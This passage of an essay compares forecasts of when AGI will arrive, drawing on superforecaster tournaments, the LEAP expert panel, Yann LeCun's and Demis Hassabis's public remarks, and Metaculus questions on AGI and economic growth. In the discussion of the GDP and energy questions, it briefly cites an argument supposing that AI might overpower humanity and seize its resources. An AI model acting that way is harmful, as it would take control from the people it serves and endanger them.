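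Samotsvety defined AGI as a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts on various topics. This Turing test is probably harder than the one in the XPT, but Samotsvety's definition has no separate requirement for programming or Atari games, so it is unclear which milestone is harder overall. The forecasts differ too much for this to matter much. The median XPT superforecaster gave advanced AI a 5% chance by 2035, while Samotsvety gave its version of AGI a 31% chance by 2030.

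ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which could account for some of the difference. But the XPT follow-up ran during the same winter, and its superforecasters were still very sceptical, though about a more demanding kind of AGI. The more obvious difference is that the institute recruited superforecasters for their accuracy, mostly on geopolitics, while Samotsvety's members also chose to spend their time on AI. Since Samotsvety is one small team, its forecasts can show that good forecasters sometimes arrive at early dates, but not that those who know AI well generally do.

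### How the short-term AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published its review that September, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. Three were language-model benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

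| What happened | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In the part of the AI forecast that can be checked, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On average, the specialists had given the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had. This weakens the case for treating the superforecasters' 2060 date as the judgment of the best available forecasters.

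Four results are limited evidence, though, and these four aren't independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, which probably explains most of the outcome in all four cases. Any group that tended to predict fast progress would have been more accurate, whether or not it understood the technology.

On climate technology, superforecasters expected less change than domain experts did, and their forecasts were closer to the outcome. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did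 worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

The institute also found no link between accuracy on these short-run questions and views about long-run catastrophic risks. The review is therefore evidence against the superforecasters' scepticism about AI in the near term, but it can't show whether 2046 was a better date than 2060. The Bostrom question will be a more direct test in 2030, when the institute can compare the superforecasters' 1% with the specialists' 9%.

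### LEAP and its experts

LEAP began in June 2025 as a three-year series of monthly surveys. Its expert panel is far larger than the XPT's group of AI specialists and has a different makeup. *Introducing LEAP* lists 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Computer scientists and industry staff make up only about 45% of the panel, and 20 of the industry members work for one of five leading AI companies. Many LEAP experts therefore study AI's effects rather than build it, whereas the AI Impacts surveys go only to AI researchers.

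The mix of experts on a panel might not affect its forecasts much. The institute compared its four kinds of expert with one another on the first three waves' questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, against about 5% expected by chance. With around 70 people in each group, the comparisons could have missed moderate differences, but there was no sign that economists consistently expected slow progress or industry staff fast progress.

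The 60 superforecasters were also close to the experts in those first waves. Where the two groups differed, the experts tended to expect more progress, as in the XPT, but the gap was much narrower. For example, both groups forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. In summer 2025, the experts' average was 7.86 and the superforecasters' was 7.50.

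### Evidence from early 2026

Karger and colleagues found the same lean in a separate study, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked about the economic effects of AI and did not ask for an AGI date, but participants did have to weigh three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- in the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day;
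- in the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people;
- in the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

The 38 superforecasters gave the slow scenario an average probability of 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. The 52 AI experts, who worked in industry and policy, averaged 38.1% and 16.1%. These gaps are small compared with the differences within each group. For example, the middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.5% to 60%.

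The AI experts also had a lower completion rate. The survey took about eight hours, and 38 of the 54 superforecasters whom the team contacted finished it, compared with only 147 of 4,866 experts, including economists. People willing to spend that long on questions about AI may have unusual views about it.

LEAP members answered a shorter version between 9 February and 2 March 2026. The table gives each group's median weight on the slow and rapid scenarios in both surveys.

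| Group | Karger and colleagues: slow | Karger and colleagues: rapid | LEAP: slow | LEAP: rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 30% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| Computer scientists | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | 25% | 15% |

In both surveys, the superforecasters tended to expect slower AI progress than the industry and policy experts did. But in LEAP, their answers were almost identical to those of the 51 computer scientists, the members most like the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. So in early 2026, superforecasters still expected slower progress than some kinds of AI expert, but not all.

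The percentages in both surveys are participants' predictions of how a panel would judge the state of AI in 2030. Since the objection described earlier, the institute has reported LEAP's first answers to this question as expected shares of the panel's vote.

The superforecasters in the Karger study were also cautious about what capable AI would do to the economy. Under the rapid scenario, their median forecast for annual US economic growth in the late 2040s was 4.0%, compared with the AI experts' 5.3%. In their written reasons, they relied most on historical growth trends, which were not a main consideration for any other group.

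### The reversal in spring 2026

The AGI dates come from LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median date was 2047, three years before the experts' 2050. Both groups thought AGI equally likely to arrive before 2100, so that condition can't explain the difference between their medians.

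A majority of the panel itself settles the question, so a forecaster has to predict both the technology and the opinions of several hundred people. Someone who expects suitable systems in 2040 but thinks the panel will argue about them until 2045 should answer 2045. The superforecasters could have given the earlier date because they expect faster progress or because they expect the panel to reach a majority sooner.

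Other answers from the same wave make the first reading more plausible. The panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about AGI. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

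The superforecasters had also raised their ratings faster than the experts. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth waves, the superforecasters' average on the Technological Richter Scale rose by 0.39, to 7.89, and the experts' by 0.20, to 8.06. The superforecasters' most common view shifted from AI as a "technology of the decade" in 2025 to a "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

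The experts still expected slightly more impact by 2040, and the three-year difference between the medians is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates. The safer conclusion is that the 2022 gap has closed. It is uncertain whether the superforecasters really expect earlier dates than the experts now.

This result appears to conflict with the February answers, in which the superforecasters gave rapid progress by 2030 a lower probability than the experts as a whole did. The two results may be compatible, since a more concentrated forecast can give the next four years a lower probability and still have an earlier median. Otherwise, the superforecasters may have changed their views between February and May, or the two questions may have led people to think differently.

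LEAP's next two waves didn't repeat the AGI question, but nothing in their results suggests that the superforecasters have returned to their earlier scepticism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. A high probability of harm doesn't necessarily mean an early date for AGI. The tenth wave, from June and July, was about benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that both groups estimated a month of access to AI was worth about $450 to its users in 2026.

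In LEAP, superforecasters no longer give later dates than the experts on their own panel, but their 2047 is still later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in December 2024. HLMI is mostly the harder milestone, because it also covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The researchers would probably have given an even earlier date by 2026 if their views had kept moving as they did between the previous two surveys. The main reason to doubt that this is a real exception is the panel's vote, since a five-year delay between AGI's arrival and general agreement about it would account for the difference. LEAP's experts gave 2050, so they also depart from the usual order.

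The gap with Metaculus is larger. In March 2026, its median date for the general AI question was September 2032, about 15 years before the superforecasters' date. Neither milestone includes all of the other's requirements. Metaculus requires a robot to assemble a model car, and LEAP requires a system to outperform leading professionals in every office job. LEAP's more demanding standard for intellectual work must account for part of the 15 years, but no question put to both groups shows how much.

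## Lab leaders who give late dates: Yann LeCun and others

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known lab leader who doesn't expect AGI soon. In April 2017 he thought machines as intelligent as people were still decades away (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*), and he was still arguing against short timelines in autumn 2026. His forecasts are clearly later than those of most other lab leaders. It is much harder to tell whether they are also later than researchers' forecasts, because he rules out early dates for human-level AI without predicting when it will arrive.

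Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is a milder case. He gives a range of years that includes Metaculus's median, so his own median could be earlier or later than the platform's.

### LeCun's jobs at Meta and AMI Labs

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, for his work on neural networks. He spent twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). His late dates were his own view rather than Meta's, since Mark Zuckerberg, who ran the company, wanted to build superintelligence and invested tens of billions of dollars in data centres for language models. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that LeCun's doubts about those models made him unpopular at Meta and that the company's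 exclusive focus on them contributed to his departure.

In November 2025, LeCun told Zuckerberg he was leaving. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris company he founded to develop a different kind of AI. It raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). LeCun counts as a lab leader in both jobs, as a chief scientist and then as a founder.

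### Three claims that are easy to confuse

LeCun's most frequent claim is that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not reach human-level intelligence. The Next Web (2024) quotes him calling them "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end". In December 2025 he said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025) that training them harder was "just never going to work", and he said much the same at Davos a month later. This claim doesn't include a date, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI by 2030 from another kind of system. It also doesn't set him apart from researchers, since Fortune (2025) reports that most academics in the field seem to share his view that scaling up language models won't be enough.

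He also says that human-level AI won't arrive within a certain number of years. Only these remarks help to place him in the order.

His third claim is that human-level AI will arrive eventually. In an interview published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He doesn't say when. In a short post, *Human Level AI* (LeCun, 2022), he wrote that researchers can't predict how long the work will take because they are missing some fundamental concepts and don't know how many. If he still thinks so, he may not have a median date.

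LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialised, not general. But he accepts that people use it to mean human-level AI, so his remarks about either can be treated as forecasts for the same milestone.

### Why he thinks predicting text is not enough

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. The number of possible words is finite, so the model can give each one a probability. LeCun says in his interview with Manyika that this method doesn't work for video, which he considers a much better source of knowledge about the physical world. Nobody knows how to calculate a useful probability distribution over every possible next frame. Most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree, can't be predicted from earlier frames.

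His solution is to predict a summary of the scene and ignore the details. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature without tracking a single molecule. The design he favours, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has two parts that learn together:

- an encoder, which turns what the system observes into an abstract summary;
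- a predictor, which uses the summary of one moment to predict the summary of the next.

Training compares the predicted summary with the encoder's summary of what happened, and adjusts both the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference. The main difficulty is that if the encoder produces the same summary for every scene, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. Training therefore also has to make the encoder keep as much information as possible about what it observes.

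If the predictor also takes account of an action, the system has what LeCun calls a world model:

predicted next state = predictor (current state, proposed action)

A system with a world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. It can do this in new situations because it only has to predict what each action would change.

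A pure language model produces one word after another instead of searching for a solution in this way. LeCun says it gives nonsense when a question differs too much from those in its training. He acknowledges that developers have moved beyond pure language models, and that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to pick the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search, and thinks a system should search among abstract states instead of strings of words.

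LeCun's favourite evidence is that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with vast amounts of recorded driving haven't built a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. He attributes the difference to how much a child has already learned from watching the world. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he argued that a four-year-old has taken in more information than the largest chatbot (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

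NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes two objections from people who replied to LeCun online. One was that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun could agree, since he thinks people build their world models during those years. The other objection, that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, is better because it suggests that his test demands more than most people would ask of a useful driver.

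### How the argument leads to a later date

If LeCun is right, the rapid improvement of language models doesn't show that human-level AI is near, because the time remaining depends on research at a much earlier stage. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that systems would have to learn how the world works from video, store and recall large amounts of information, reason and plan. Researchers would then have to make all these abilities work together.

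LeCun thought AI still had far to go in planning. To travel from New York to Paris, a person makes a broad plan and divides it into smaller steps, eventually down to individual movements. Engineers can build a robot dog that plans a path to the kitchen and then works out how to move its legs, but they have to design the two levels by hand. LeCun said nobody had built a system that learned the levels itself. In his own field, he said, researchers had been trying to teach systems from video for ten years and had made significant progress only in the last two or three.

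Hardware could cause a further delay. LeCun estimated that matching the computing power of a human brain would take 100,000 to a million of the processors then used for AI, and that hardware might reach that level in the next couple of decades.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from missing ideas to a late date. If nobody knows how many ideas are missing, the forecast should be very uncertain, and the date could be early as well as late. LeCun's 2022 post allowed that some of the ideas might be "around the corner". He also supports a late date with the field's history. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that human-level AI was almost certainly harder than researchers think because it always had been in the field's 70 years (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't depend on world models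 or JEPA.

The technical argument also applies much better to some milestones than to others. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. NDTV reports that Elon Musk declared that November that superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. LeCun did not dispute the mathematics in his reply, but pointed to self-driving cars and robots.

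LeCun's disagreement with other lab leaders is partly about what counts as AGI. They give more weight to intellectual work, while he won't call a system human-level until it can also cope with the physical world. Language models could therefore do most office work without proving him wrong about human-level intelligence.

### What his dated remarks rule out

LeCun's most quoted forecast is that AGI is "clearly not" coming "in the next 5 years". He wrote this on LinkedIn in December 2023, according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). This puts his median date after December 2028.

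He went further in the March 2024 interview, saying the research would take "at least a decade and probably much more". That puts his median after March 2034, probably well after. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* reports a similar estimate from his time at Meta.

The Brown lecture contains LeCun's clearest remark on timing since he left Meta. He said that "at the very best", people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, but they would not yet have reached human intelligence. Since this is his best case, it implies that he sees almost no chance of human-level AI before April 2031. His median must be later, but the remark doesn't show by how much.

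In September 2026, Yann LeCun said at the Paris university Sciences Po that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge one day but not in the next three years, according to a paraphrase in Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

These remarks all give minimum waiting times, so the drop from "decades" in 2017 to ten years, five years and finally three doesn't necessarily mean that LeCun's forecast got earlier. Someone who has always expected human-level AI in 2045 could have made every one of these remarks. The "three years" remark came in a discussion of whether AI would soon be dangerous, and LeCun could make his point without ruling out human-level AI for any longer than that.

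### LeCun compared with each group

LeCun gives later dates than most other lab leaders. Kahn reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Davos audience in January 2026 that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Less than three months later, LeCun ruled out human-level AI within five years even in the best case. His stricter standard explains some of the difference, but he also rejects the industry's expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence, calling it "complete BS".

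LeCun's forecast is probably later than Metaculus's too. In March 2026, Metaculus's median for the general AI question was September 2032. For LeCun's median to be earlier than that, the probability he gives to AGI having arrived would have to rise from almost zero in April 2031 to more than half within 17 months. That would be odd for someone who insists that progress will be gradual and that AGI is "not going to be an event".

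A system could meet the Metaculus criteria without having everything LeCun means by human-level intelligence, so he might give an earlier date for the Metaculus question than for his own milestone. The Metaculus requirement most likely to make his date later is assembling a model car, because he thinks robots won't be able to handle unfamiliar tasks like this until they have world models.

Metaculus's weak AGI question has no such requirement, and a system could pass all its tests without being able to handle the physical world. LeCun could accept the August 2028 forecast for that question without contradicting anything he has said about human-level AI.

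None of LeCun's remarks shows that his median is later than the researchers'. The latest minimum he has given in recent years, in an interview, is "at least a decade and probably much more", which means March 2034 or later. The researchers' HLMI date was 2047 in the survey closest to that interview and 2042 in the next one. "Much more" could mean the further 13 years needed to reach 2047, but he didn't say so.

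LeCun came closest to giving a late date at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when asked whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime. LeCun is in his sixties and could easily live past 2042, so an arrival after his death might well be later than the researchers' median. But he said only "possibly", and superintelligence is a harder milestone than human-level AI. Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026), a report from the same summit, gives only the forecast that AGI is "still years away".

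In the 2024 interview, however, LeCun said he could see a path to human-level intelligence and hoped that the field might "perhaps succeed" before he had to retire. Although this was a hope rather than a forecast, he would be unlikely to express it if he thought the goal was 50 years away.

LeCun's forecast may really be later than the researchers' at low probabilities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, conducted two months before his LinkedIn remark, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If "clearly not" means a chance below 10%, LeCun's forecast wouldn't reach 10% until after December 2028. However, his milestone is harder than HLMI in one respect, because it requires a system to learn new skills as quickly as a person.

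Even if the milestones matched, this wouldn't make LeCun unusual among researchers. The combined forecast is an average, so a minority who expected HLMI very soon could have produced much of that 10%. Many respondents may have been as sure as LeCun that it wouldn't happen within five years.

### His charge that executives have a vested interest

LeCun attributes other leaders' early dates to commercial interest. "Don't listen to CEOs", he told Axios in 2026, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Capacity, which quotes the interview, says he was mainly objecting to forecasts of mass job losses. He had made a similar charge about AGI dates in 2023, when Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia predicted that AI would be "fairly competitive" with people in less than five years. OODA Loop quotes LeCun's reply that people who believe in AGI have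 to buy more of Nvidia's processors.

The same suspicion now applies to LeCun, because AMI Labs raised its money on the argument that language models will fail to reach human-level intelligence, which gives him a financial reason to keep making it. But he was already giving late dates years before AMI existed, when he worked at Meta and it was investing heavily in the models he criticised.

LeCun doesn't think everything these executives say is good for business. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him calling Amodei's and Altman's warnings that AI could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He may still see a commercial benefit in the warnings, since De Agostini reports his concern that large companies will use fear of AI to get rules that keep out smaller competitors. Predicting that AGI will come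 early is a different claim from warning about its dangers, and an executive could profit from one while losing from the other.

### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis agrees with part of LeCun's criticism. At Davos in January 2026 he said that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that reaching it might take "one or two more breakthroughs". According to Kahn, Hassabis thought the missing abilities were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. LeCun's list also includes memory, reasoning and planning. But Hassabis expects AGI in "five to 10 years", so we can infer little about when someone expects AGI from their belief that current models are insufficient.

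Counted from January 2026, his range runs from January 2031 to January 2036. It starts just after the one to four years that Sarma and colleagues report for leaders at frontier laboratories, so his forecast is later than those of most of his peers. In February 2026, Metaculus's median for the general AI question was 2033, near the middle of his range.

Kahn reports that Hassabis also said at Davos that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving "within the decade", which could mean by the end of 2030 or within ten years. The first reading puts his median about three years earlier than Metaculus's, and the second puts it in January 2036, about three years later. Neither fits his range of "five to 10 years" well, because half of the probability would fall before the range begins on the first reading and after it ends on the second. If the range was his best guess with a margin on either side, his median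 was about mid-2033, almost the same as Metaculus's.

Hassabis and the Metaculus question also define AGI too differently for their dates to show who expects slower progress. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The Metaculus question doesn't require that level of creativity, but it does require robotics. If his definition is harder to meet, even a median of 2036 wouldn't show that he expects slower progress than Metaculus forecasters do.

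Hassabis's whole range is earlier than the researchers' HLMI date of 2042, which fits the usual order, although HLMI is in some respects the harder milestone. He is therefore an exception only if the usual order requires lab leaders to give earlier dates than Metaculus, and even then only on one reading of what he said.

The table compares both men with the forecasts closest in time to each remark.

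| Speaker | Role at the time | Date | Words | Milestone | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | December 2023 | "clearly not in the next 5 years" | AGI | Later than most leaders; undecided against the researchers' median |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | March 2024 | "at least a decade and probably much more" | Human-level AI | Later than most leaders and probably Metaculus; undecided against the researchers' median |
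| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | "five to 10 years" | AGI with all human cognitive capabilities | Later than most leaders; undecided against Metaculus; earlier than the researchers' HLMI date |
| Yann LeCun | Executive chairman, AMI Labs | February 2026 | "Possibly not in mine" | Superintelligence | Undecided, because no probability or year is clear |
| Yann LeCun | Executive chairman, AMI Labs | April 2026 | "not yet at human intelligence" within five years, "at the very best" | Human-level intelligence | Later than most leaders and probably Metaculus; undecided against the researchers' median |
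| Yann LeCun | Executive chairman, AMI Labs | September 2026 | Not in the next three years (paraphrase) | Intelligence superior to people's | Later than the earliest leaders; undecided against Metaculus and the researchers |

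## Platform questions with later dates than the researchers' median

Some Metaculus questions linked to AI have median dates well after 2042, the year that researchers gave for HLMI in December 2024. In February 2026, for example, the median date for the first year in which world GDP jumps by 30% was 2059. These questions are about the economy or energy use, which could take much longer to change than AI itself, so their late dates don't show that the platform is more cautious than the researchers. On questions about what AI can do, Metaculus's dates are earlier than the researchers', apart from one near tie in autumn 2025.

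### The questions in order of difficulty

The table lists the milestones roughly from least to most demanding. The last column matters because some of these forecasts have moved by years within a few months.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast | When Metaculus showed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | About 1,800 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | October 2026 |
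| General AI | About 1,900 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | October 2026 |
| Transformative AI | 163 | May 2042 | April 2031 to January 2069 | About October 2025 |
| World GDP 30% above any earlier year | 114 | October 2059 | August 2038 to 2134 | February 2026 |
| World energy use 30% above any earlier year | 40 | August 2073 | April 2038 to 2175 | About October 2025 |

Transformative AI usually means AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The Metaculus user nostramus, who wrote a related question, quotes a more exact definition from Ajeya Cotra: software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. Annual growth would have to rise from 2–3% to 20–30%, enough to more than double world output in four years. Cotra assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, so a system could qualify before growth had actually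 sped up. Longterm Wiki summarises the milestone in Metaculus's question as AI that achieves scientific and technological progress that would otherwise take decades. Either milestone is much more demanding than the one in the general AI question, since a system could pass exams and assemble a model car without changing the economy much.

Metaculus's *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) counts growth from any cause, not just AI, as long as output is 30% higher than in every earlier year, which rules out a rebound from a recession. The energy question works the same way. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an argument that the energy question is preferable because GDP might collapse if AI overpowered humanity and seized its resources, but energy use would probably still soar.

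All of these dates are forecasts. Metaculus resolves a question only when something meets its criteria or the deadline passes, and in October 2026 it had not resolved either AGI question. A system qualifies for the general AI question if someone demonstrates that it meets every criterion, its developers credibly state that it can, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does. The weak AGI forecast put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system met the criteria, and others may not have updated their answers.

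### A near tie on transformative AI

Only the GDP and energy questions are clearly later than both of the researchers' recent HLMI dates, 2047 and 2042. Metaculus's *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) came close. Its median was June 2037 in July 2025. Later that year it was February 2039, with 156 forecasters and a 10.4% chance that the date would fall after 2100. The median then moved to November 2039 and, by about the end of October, to May 2042. In February 2026 it had fallen to May 2040.

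Metaculus's date for transformative AI, May 2042, matches the researchers' newer HLMI date, but Metaculus could still be the later forecaster because the milestones differ. AI could probably speed up growth tenfold without being better and cheaper than people at every task. If so, transformative AI is the easier milestone, and someone who expected it in 2042 would have to expect HLMI in 2042 or later.

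But the researchers' date, unlike Metaculus's, assumes undisrupted science and would probably be later without that condition. The two forecasts were also about ten months apart, and a difference of a few months either way is too small to settle the order. The 163 people who answered are a small part of the platform. A much larger group of its forecasters had a median of June 2033 on the general AI question at the time.

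### Whether the GDP question is about AGI

The GDP question's date of 2059 is 17 years later than the researchers' median of 2042, a gap too large to dismiss as noise. But it does not show that Metaculus forecasters expect HLMI later than researchers do, because growth of 30% a year is in most respects a harder milestone. Capable machines would have to exist, and companies would have to build and use them on an enormous scale.

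*Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from a Metaculus contest, discusses why economic growth might not follow AGI. AGI systems could be too expensive to run in large numbers, a badly designed system could cause a disaster that shrinks the economy, or growth of 30% could be extremely hard to achieve even with superhuman help. World GDP has not grown by more than 6.6% in any of the last 60 years.

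The essay also gives reasons to expect explosive growth. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, annual growth rises from 4.3% to 45% once machines supply labour alongside people. World output has also doubled faster over time, taking roughly 1,500 years after year zero, then about 320 years, then 80, 40 and 20. But the doubling time has stayed at about 20 years since the first half or middle of the twentieth century, so anyone who expects explosive growth has to explain why the acceleration would resume.

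Metaculus's forecasts for superintelligence are very early, which suggests that strict criteria alone did not produce the late dates. In October 2026, 357 forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI, which would put it around January 2030. Metaculus has used two definitions of superintelligence, both clearly more demanding than the general AI criteria, according to the essay. One requires a system to match the best people in each field at anything a person could do in 2021 and to be capable of discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

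The January 2030 date for superintelligence is only a rough estimate, since it comes ten months before the median for general AI, which should be easier to achieve. But even if weak AGI arrives at its upper quartile, November 2029, and superintelligence takes its upper quartile of another 117 months, superintelligence would arrive in August 2039, still before the researchers' HLMI date. The platform forecasts are later than the researchers' median only on questions about AI's effect on the world economy.

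A comparison with XPT participants is a fairer test of whether Metaculus forecasters are cautious about growth. In February 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave about a 30% chance that world GDP would grow by at least 30% in some year before 2100. Both the AI specialists and the superforecasters in the XPT later gave a lower probability to growth above 15%, an easier milestone.

### Comparison with full automation of labour

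The researchers' strictest milestone is full automation of labour, which they expected in 2098 in the newest survey. Metaculus's date for 30% growth is about 40 years earlier, and even its date for the jump in energy use is 25 years earlier. The order is the same at lower probabilities. Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers in 2023 gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037, while Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave 30% growth a 25% chance by August 2038.

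The usual order therefore returns when a strict platform question is compared with a strict survey question. The comparison is loose, though, because neither milestone guarantees the other. The economy could grow by 30% while a few occupations still needed people, and high costs or regulation could hold growth back even if every occupation were automatable. The comparison also relies on the researchers' least stable answer. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts team is unsure why researchers expect full automation so much later than HLMI, and for anyone who distrusts that later date, Metaculus's earlier one is weak evidence that the usual order holds.

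In February 2022, the median Metaculus forecast was that the share of Americans working or looking for work would fall below 10% in 2224, with a 41% chance that this would not happen by 2300. That median was later than even the researchers' 2164 date for full automation in that year's survey.

These forecasts are also about different things, because people may keep working after machines can do their jobs. The contest essay explains this with comparative advantage. Even if machines were better at everything, their owners would use them where they earned most, which could leave the less valuable work to people. Metaculus forecasters still seem to expect something like this. In October 2026, a group of 28 put the American employment-to-population ratio at about 40% five years after AGI. A late date for the end of work is therefore weak evidence of when they expect machines to be capable of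 it.

### A consistency check

Metaculus also has a question about the wait between AGI and rapid growth, and its answer seems to contradict the late GDP date. Metaculus's *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* is about when world GDP will first be 25% higher than in every earlier year. In July 2026 the median answer was 3.35 years after AGI. The obvious check is to add this wait to the median date for general AI:

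expected date of 25% growth = median date for general AI + median wait

The table does this for three periods in which the forecasts are close together in time.

| Period | General AI median | Median wait for 25% growth | Sum | Median date for 30% growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 2055 | 3.6 years | About 2059 | 2127 | About 68 years |
| About October 2025 | June 2033 | 3.36 years | About October 2036 | January 2055 | About 18 years |
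| February 2026 | April 2033 | 4.07 years | About May 2037 | October 2059 | About 22 years |

This comparison needs forecasts made at the same time. Some Metaculus pages from 2025 show older forecasts of a 4.16-year wait and a GDP date of October 2050. Adding that wait to a general AI date of 2033 also gives 2037, but the gap between 2037 and the GDP date then appears to be only 13 years.

Much of the gap of around 20 years comes from a condition in the question about the wait, which applies only if both AGI and 25% growth happen. That question leaves out all futures in which AGI arrives but growth never reaches 25%, while the GDP question includes them.

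Another forecast shows how common people expect those futures to be. In Metaculus's *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance of at least 30% growth in one of the 15 years after human-level AI. With that figure, AGI makes growth more likely than not only once AGI itself is very likely:

chance of AGI needed = 0.5 / 0.58 = about 86%

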